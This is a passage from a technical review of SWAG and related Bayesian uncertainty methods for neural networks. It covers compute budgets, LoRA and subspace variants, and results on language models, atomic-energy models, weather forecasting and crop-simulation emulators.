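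Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation that it is a research tool. According to Jordahn and colleagues, the largest such experiment, by Izmailov and others in 2021, included chains that took more than 60 million epochs to converge on CIFAR-10, equivalent to 200,000 ordinary runs of 300 epochs. Other researchers have questioned whether even these chains explored the whole posterior.

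Wilson and Izmailov used this method as a reference on a regression problem small enough to make it practical, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units. They combined 200 chains to get a nearly exact predictive distribution. A deep ensemble of 50 networks came much closer to this distribution than a variational Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight. The variational Gaussian was far too confident in the gaps between groups of data points. More samples brought the deep ensemble closer to the reference but hardly changed the variational result.

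The experiment didn't include SWAG. Like the variational method, a SWAG fit would be confined to one basin, but it also records covariances between weights, so we can't infer its error from this result.

SWAG had mixed results against less computationally demanding Monte Carlo methods. Maddox and colleagues found that it had a lower NLL than ordinary Langevin sampling, which adds noise to SGD while the learning rate falls. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests, cyclical Langevin sampling did far better than SWAG, but with much more training. Those tests compared the methods' predictions and did not measure how close each method is to the posterior.

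### Choosing by budget

When only one training run is possible, SWAG is the best-supported choice if there is enough compute for about 30 forward passes per input. The averaging phase should fit within the normal training time, because doubling that time would be enough to train a second network. If only one pass is possible, the SWA network with a fitted temperature is the better option. For large photographs, averaging predictions over random crops is worth trying first, since it needs no new training and hardly any storage.

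With two to five runs, a good approach is to fit SWAG to each network and average the samples from all of them. The covariance scale and temperature should be chosen for the whole mixture, not for each fit separately, and the scales tried should include zero, which gives MultiSWA. If the averaging phase is nearly as long as a training run, the result should be compared with a plain ensemble that uses the same total number of epochs.

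With ten or more training runs, a plain ensemble is a good starting point. Ensembles of SWA networks are also worth testing because they need no extra computation at prediction time, and they did better than plain ensembles on some of Jordahn and colleagues' datasets, though worse on others. Sampling weights around each SWA mean is hard to justify unless detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more than good probabilities on familiar ones.

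When memory at prediction time is short, storing SWAG's deviations for a whole network is a poor choice. Twenty SWAG fits of rank 100 take as much space as 2,040 networks, and saving 200 samples instead still takes the space of 200 networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer Laplace in this case. Dropout also needs only one stored network, if there is time for repeated passes. If there is room for a handful of networks, independently trained ones will work better than the same number of SWAG samples from one run.

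## Use on language models and scientific models

A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. SWAG with $K = 20$ stores 22 vectors of that size, which take up about 308 gigabytes, and a little more in practice because two-byte numbers are too imprecise for its variances. Researchers therefore fit the Gaussian to a much smaller set of parameters and keep the rest of the model fixed. Many scientific networks are small enough for ordinary SWAG, and researchers can check their predictions against a simulator or later measurements.

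### Subspace inference

Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues proposed subspace inference in 2019. It starts from a trained network $\bar w$, such as the SWA mean, and considers only the weights it can reach by moving in $k$ chosen directions:

$$w = \bar w + Pz$$

The columns of the $d \times k$ matrix $P$ are the directions, for example the main ones along which SGD moved, and $z$ holds the $k$ coordinates. Bayes' rule then applies to $z$ alone:

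$$p(z \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(\mathcal D \mid \bar w + Pz)\,p(z)$$

If the loss is quadratic with its minimum at $\bar w$, this posterior has covariance $\tfrac1N (P^\top H P)^{-1}$, which is only $k \times k$. SWAG takes both its directions and its widths from the SGD trajectory. Subspace inference can use the same directions but gets the widths from the loss, so the widths don't depend on the learning rate or the gradient noise.

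How much uncertainty is kept depends on which directions are varied. In the tilted valley of the background section, the posterior variance is $1/N$ along the valley and $0.01/N$ across it, so varying the weights only along the valley keeps 99% of the total variance. Varying only the first weight keeps far less, because moving along the valley requires changing both weights together. The first weight's variance is $0.505/N$ in the full posterior, but with the second weight fixed it falls to $1/(50.5N)$, about 25 times less.

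In any Gaussian posterior, fixing some weights never increases the variance of the others, and it reduces the variance of those correlated with the fixed weights. A method that varies only part of a network therefore tends to understate the uncertainty about the network's weights.

Subspace inference alone doesn't solve the storage problem, because each of the $k$ columns of $P$ has one entry per network weight. Ten directions for the 7-billion-weight model would take 140 gigabytes. Language models need directions that the computer can reconstruct from much less stored data.

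### SWAG over adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W^0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W^0 + AB$$

If $W^0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter rank $r$ of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. Adapting two matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million numbers. Onal, Flöge and colleagues applied SWAG to such adapters in 2024. At $K = 10$, their method stores 12 vectors of 4.2 million numbers each, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes per number.

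Averaging adapters is more complicated than averaging ordinary weights because the model uses the product $AB$, and the product of two means differs from the mean of the products. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, equal to 1 and 3 in one snapshot and 3 and 1 in the next. Both snapshots have a product of 3, but averaging makes $A$ and $B$ both 2, which gives a product of 4. The error is small when the snapshots are close together.

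*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* avoids this problem by placing a small square matrix $R$ between two fixed ones:

$$W = W^0 + ARB$$

Training changes only the $r^2$ entries of $R$, called the core matrix. The weights are linear in $R$, so averaging the core matrices is exactly the same as averaging the full weights. A Gaussian over $R$ is also a Gaussian over $W$, with covariance

$$(B^\top \otimes A)\,\Sigma_R\,(B^\top \otimes A)^\top$$

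where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. This is subspace inference with $P = B^\top \otimes A$, and the computer never has to write $P$ out.

The fixed matrices come from the pretrained weights. A singular value decomposition splits $W^0$ into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, and the method keeps the top $r$. In a test on easy science questions with LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, accuracy was 82% with these directions and 38% with random ones, both at $r = 32$. That test used the Laplace approximation instead of SWAG, but a subspace without good solutions limits both methods, whatever covariance they use.

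### Results on language models

The main tests used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that classifies text. SWAG started after 10 or 25 epochs of fine-tuning, with $K = 10$ and 15 sampled networks. The table gives medians for CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and for RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The adapters have rank 8 and the core matrices rank 25.

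| Method | Numbers stored | CoLA accuracy | CoLA ECE | CoLA NLL | RTE NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 0.8 million | 87.0% | 0.125 | 0.933 | 1.072 |
| SWAG over adapters | 9.4 million | 87.4% | 0.037 | 0.351 | 0.388 |
| Core matrices | 60,000 | 86.9% | 0.099 | 0.465 | 0.957 |
| SWAG over core matrices | 0.7 million | 86.9% | 0.049 | 0.378 | 0.510 |
| Laplace over core matrices | 0.2 million | 86.3% | 0.038 | 0.356 | 0.321 |

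SWAG hardly changed accuracy on CoLA but greatly improved the predicted probabilities. Using core matrices cut the storage for the Gaussian by a factor of 13, but made NLL slightly worse on CoLA and clearly worse on RTE.

Much of the improvement came from correcting extreme overconfidence, which doesn't require a distribution over weights. A model that is right 87% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.87 has an NLL of 0.386. SWAG did only slightly better on CoLA. On RTE, SWAG over core matrices was 89.2% accurate, and a constant confidence of 0.892 would have given an NLL of 0.342 instead of 0.510. The baselines did not include an adapter with a fitted temperature, which would be the natural comparison.

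The low-rank part of the covariance mattered more here than in the 2019 image networks. The table gives the NLL on CoLA for different values of $K$, where $K = 0$ means using only the variances.

| SWAG rank | Adapters, $r = 8$ | Core matrices, $r = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0.933 | 0.516 |
| 0 | 0.773 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

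Two deviations gave most of the gain, and the differences above $K = 5$ are within the variation between runs. If the code follows the printed formula, which omits the division by $K - 1$, changing $K$ also changes the scale of the covariance as well as its rank.

#### A larger model

SWAG did less well on LLaMA2-7B, tested on three sets of multiple-choice questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). It stored five deviations of core matrices with $r = 64$, which took 6.4 million numbers, or about 26 megabytes.

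| Method | OpenBookQA NLL | ARC-Easy NLL | ARC-Challenge NLL | ARC-Challenge ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SWAG | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.299 |
| SWAG | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.205 |
| Before Laplace | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.233 |
| Laplace | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.079 |

Assigning equal probability to each of a question's four options gives an NLL of 1.39. On ARC-Challenge, SWAG had a worse NLL than this, although its top answer was right 62% of the time.

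The comparison with Laplace was uneven in three ways. SWAG began collecting snapshots at epoch 10, while Laplace used the weights from epoch 5, and on ARC-Challenge the extra training made the model more overconfident. SWAG also ran at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. If the variance of the weights is proportional to the learning rate, as in the parabola theory, this made the Gaussian's variance ten times smaller. Laplace also automatically fitted the strength of its prior to the training data, while SWAG's covariance scale stayed fixed. Using later weights for Laplace or tuning SWAG's scale could change the ranking, so the result is stronger evidence against this SWAG setup than against SWAG in general.

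These tests also provide little evidence about free text. Each question needs only one probability per option, so 15 sampled models can supply the probabilities in 15 passes. All 15 models would have to process every token to write a paragraph with a Bayesian model average.

#### Unfamiliar text

Sampling is supposed to help a model recognise inputs unlike its training data. For this purpose, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

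$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy of the samples} + \text{disagreement between them}$$

If one sampled network gives "grammatical" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The average of the two probabilities is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. The difference of 0.368 comes from the networks' disagreement, and only this part measures uncertainty about the weights.

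*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on CoLA and then mixed in film reviews and sentences from a paraphrase dataset. The table shows the probability that a random unfamiliar sentence scored higher than a random CoLA sentence. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Paraphrase data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Core matrices without SWAG, total entropy | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| SWAG over core matrices, total entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 |
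| SWAG over core matrices, disagreement only | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| SWAG over adapters, total entropy | 0.44 | 0.48 |

SWAG over adapters had the best NLL on CoLA among the SWAG versions but was worse than guessing at this task. For the core matrices, sampling helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other. The disagreement between samples, which SWAG adds, was the weaker signal.

One likely reason is that most of the model's weights are fixed, so every sample shares any wrong fact or poor representation of film reviews they contain. Keeping these weights fixed has some justification, since pretraining text constrained them far more than a few thousand fine-tuning examples could. But the samples still can't capture any uncertainty about them that remained after pretraining.

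### Comparison with human disagreement

Before adapters became the usual target for SWAG, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues fitted it while fine-tuning a smaller RoBERTa model (*Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, 2023). The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They took one snapshot of the weights per epoch, sampled 20 networks from the fitted distribution and repeated each experiment five times.

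The test sets, SNLI and MNLI, have five human labels for each pair of sentences, so the group could compare the model's probabilities with the distribution of those labels. They used cross-entropy, the NLL averaged over the human labels.

| Training and test data | Measure | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, SNLI | Accuracy | 90.80% | 91.47% | 91.59% |
| SNLI, SNLI | Cross-entropy | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
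| MNLI, MNLI (same genres) | Accuracy | 86.53% | 87.60% | 87.76% |
| MNLI, MNLI (same genres) | Cross-entropy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SNLI, MNLI (same genres) | Accuracy | 77.31% | 79.67% | 79.33% |
| SNLI, MNLI (same genres) | Cross-entropy | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Averaging the weights produced nearly all the gain in accuracy. Sampling then improved the match with human labels in every comparison, including those where the model had trained on the other dataset. On SICK, a third dataset with sentences in a different style, neither method made a clear difference, and accuracy stayed near 57%.

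Talman and colleagues conclude that SWAG reflects human disagreement better, but lower confidence across all pairs could also explain the results. Suppose people split four to one on a pair and the model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99. Counting only those two answers, the cross-entropy is 0.93. Lowering the model's confidence to 0.9 on every pair would reduce the cross-entropy in this example to 0.54, without identifying which pairs people disagree about. The study had no temperature-scaled baseline and no ensemble.

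SWAG estimates uncertainty about the weights, but the labels mostly measure ambiguity in the sentences. A better test would compare, for each sentence pair, how much SWAG's samples disagree with how much the human annotators disagree.

### Energies of atoms

In materials science, neural networks can replace slow quantum calculations of the energy and forces in a group of atoms. The network's predictions can be checked by running the quantum calculation. Willow and colleagues trained such a network on 48,000 arrangements of liquid boron nitride, then tested it on 6,000 more liquid arrangements and 5,000 solid ones. The training data included no solids, so a useful uncertainty estimate should have risen sharply on the solid arrangements.

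The SWAG runs lasted 1,000 epochs and saved weights during the last 40%. Preliminary tests used ranks of 20 and 40. The group trained 20 runs and reported the one with the best combined score for accuracy, calibration and detection of solids. Every network also predicted a variance for its energy and forces. In the table, energy errors are root-mean-square values in electronvolts, and detection is the chance that a randomly chosen solid had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen liquid.

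| Method | Error, liquid | Error, solid | Calibration error, solid | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.20 | 7.39 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| SWAG | 0.23 | 8.18 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| IVON | 0.97 | 10.79 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Ten networks | 0.14 | 6.94 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

SWAG was well calibrated for the energies of liquids, with a calibration error (the mean squared gap between stated and actual coverage) of 0.011, against 0.034 for the ensemble. It failed for solids, where its error was 0.33, the value expected if no interval contained the true energy.

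The group then tried to correct the intervals by learning a map from each stated confidence level to the actual coverage. This reduced the ensemble's calibration error on solids from 0.21 to 0.0003 but left SWAG's at 0.33, because relabelling confidence levels can't help when even the widest intervals miss the true value.

SWAG's detection score was also unstable. In the preliminary runs, which lasted 500 epochs, its average ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 depending on the settings, and a version trained with a simpler loss reached 0.95. Single networks without sampling varied even more, from 0.50 to 1.00 across learning rates. A good SWAG score in one run therefore doesn't guarantee a good score in the next, and the final score of 0.58 doesn't show that SWAG always misses solids. The ensemble, by contrast, scored 1.00 with both losses.

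### Weather and time series

Yadav and colleagues also included MultiSWAG in their ClimaX experiments, with ten fits and 19 samples per forecast. They propose a rival method, stochastic attention, which modifies a transformer's attention layers. These layers normally compute a weighted average over parts of their input. Stochastic attention instead draws a few parts at random, using the weights as probabilities, and averages those. Its only setting is the number of draws, which they chose on held-out data.

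The table gives the calibration distance (0 is best) before and after stretching the forecasts around their mean, the width of the stretched intervals in m²/s², and the preparation time on one GPU.

| Method | Distance | After stretching | Width | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.225 | 0.068 | 1,040 | 28.6 hours |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 972 | 11.9 days |
| Contextual dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 34.7 hours |
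| Stochastic attention | 0.047 | not applied | 672 | 3 minutes |

MultiSWAG took ten times as much training as SWAG but performed almost no better. All ten fits started from the same pretrained model, so they probably ended close together, unlike networks trained from separate random weights. The fits also made no allowance for noise in the data, the same omission that had made the SWAG intervals too narrow.

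Stochastic attention clearly takes less compute, but its advantage in interval width is smaller than it looks because its intervals covered only 80% of the true values, while the stretched intervals of the other methods covered 92% to 93%. For Gaussian errors, raising coverage from 80% to 92.5% takes intervals 1.39 times as wide, which would increase stochastic attention's width from 672 to about 930, the same as contextual dropout's and 11% narrower than SWAG's. Stochastic attention's average forecast was also slightly less accurate than SWAG's, with a correlation of 0.957 against 0.969.

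The same group tested TimesFM, a pretrained model for time series, on electricity-transformer data with 100 samples per forecast. Over 665 test windows, stochastic attention's 95% intervals covered 88% of the true values, while those of SWAG, MultiSWAG and the other methods covered between 4% and 34%. Stretching the other methods' intervals raised their coverage to between 93% and 96%, with intervals 1.4 to 2.6 times as wide as those of stochastic attention. The group that ran these baselines also designed stochastic attention, but the gap before stretching was so large that slightly better settings probably would not have closed it.

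### Crop simulation

SWAG gave much better intervals in Saadati, Panelo and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale*. They trained a network to imitate APSIM, a crop simulator that takes about two minutes per run. The network had four hidden layers of at most 256 units, so storing many copies was easy. It learned from 1.8 million simulations to predict 13 quantities, such as flowering time and grain weight, with another 200,000 kept for testing.

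SWAG's 95% intervals covered 95.7% of the simulated values overall, and between 92.5% and 98.1% of those for each of the 13 quantities. The network's uncertainty correlated with its absolute error at 0.47. Even with perfect uncertainty estimates, this correlation wouldn't reach 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. For a single Gaussian prediction whose standard deviation varies by half its mean, the highest possible correlation is about 0.51. The limit is higher here because the group averaged over 13 quantities, so 0.47 is useful but leaves room for improvement.

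The results may differ from those for the weather forecasts because a simulator's output depends almost entirely on its inputs, so there is little noise for SWAG to leave out. The spread also reflects the learning rate, which the group raised during the averaging phase to get more varied networks. This increased the root-mean-square error from 0.237 to 0.257 in standardised units. The group did not compare SWAG with a deep ensemble or any other uncertainty method.

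Saadati and colleagues then searched 100,000 combinations of maize traits for those with high yields in future climates. They discarded predictions whose standard deviation exceeded 40% of the mean. For the 246 best combinations, they ran APSIM itself under 192 future conditions, giving 47,232 comparisons. On average, the network underestimated yields by about 50 grams per square metre, and its normalised error was 12.3%.

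These comparisons tested yields and rankings but not the SWAG intervals, so the intervals, though well tested on random combinations, are untested on the unusual ones the search selected. Calculating their coverage on the 47,232 runs would have needed no new simulations.

### Practical lessons

*Adam changes the shape of the Gaussian.* Most of these models trained with a version of Adam instead of SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its batch gradient. Suppose the gradient noise follows the curvature, so that a weight with curvature $\lambda$ has batch-gradient variance $\lambda/B$. Near the minimum, Adam multiplies its step by about $\sqrt{B/\lambda}$. Putting this into the small-step formula for the variance of one weight gives

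$$V \approx \frac{\eta}{2B}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\lambda}} = \frac{\eta}{2\sqrt{B\lambda}}$$

For curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the posterior variance is 100 times larger in the flat direction. Under these assumptions, SGD gives equal variances, while Adam gives a ratio of 10, which is closer to the posterior. But Adam adjusts individual weights, not combinations of them. In the tilted valley, both weights have equally large gradients, so Adam scales them equally and loses its advantage over SGD. The formula also means that a learning rate or covariance scale tuned for SGD won't carry over to Adam.

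*Short fine-tuning runs give few snapshots.* With one snapshot per epoch, each standard deviation estimated from a five-epoch averaging phase has a typical error of 35%, even if the snapshots are independent. Taking several snapshots per epoch improves the estimates only in directions where the loss curves sharply, and a run long enough to settle in the flat directions may overfit. It makes sense to start averaging near the epoch with the lowest validation NLL, keep the learning rate high enough for the snapshots to differ, and then tune the covariance scale. The Laplace tests on LLaMA2-7B support choosing the starting point carefully, since moving from epoch 5 to epoch 3 reduced the ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.060 to 0.043 for core matrices with $r = 32$.

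Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, so sampled networks don't need the extra normalisation pass.

*Several independently trained adapters are a baseline that takes little compute.* A SWAG fit with $K = 10$ stores as many numbers as 12 adapters. Training 12 adapters takes more compute than the SWAG fit, but fine-tuning runs are often short, and prediction takes 12 passes instead of 15 or more. Since the ClimaX fits gained almost nothing from repeated training, it's worth first training two or three adapters, with different random starting values and data orders, to check whether they disagree on inputs where the SWAG samples are all wrong.
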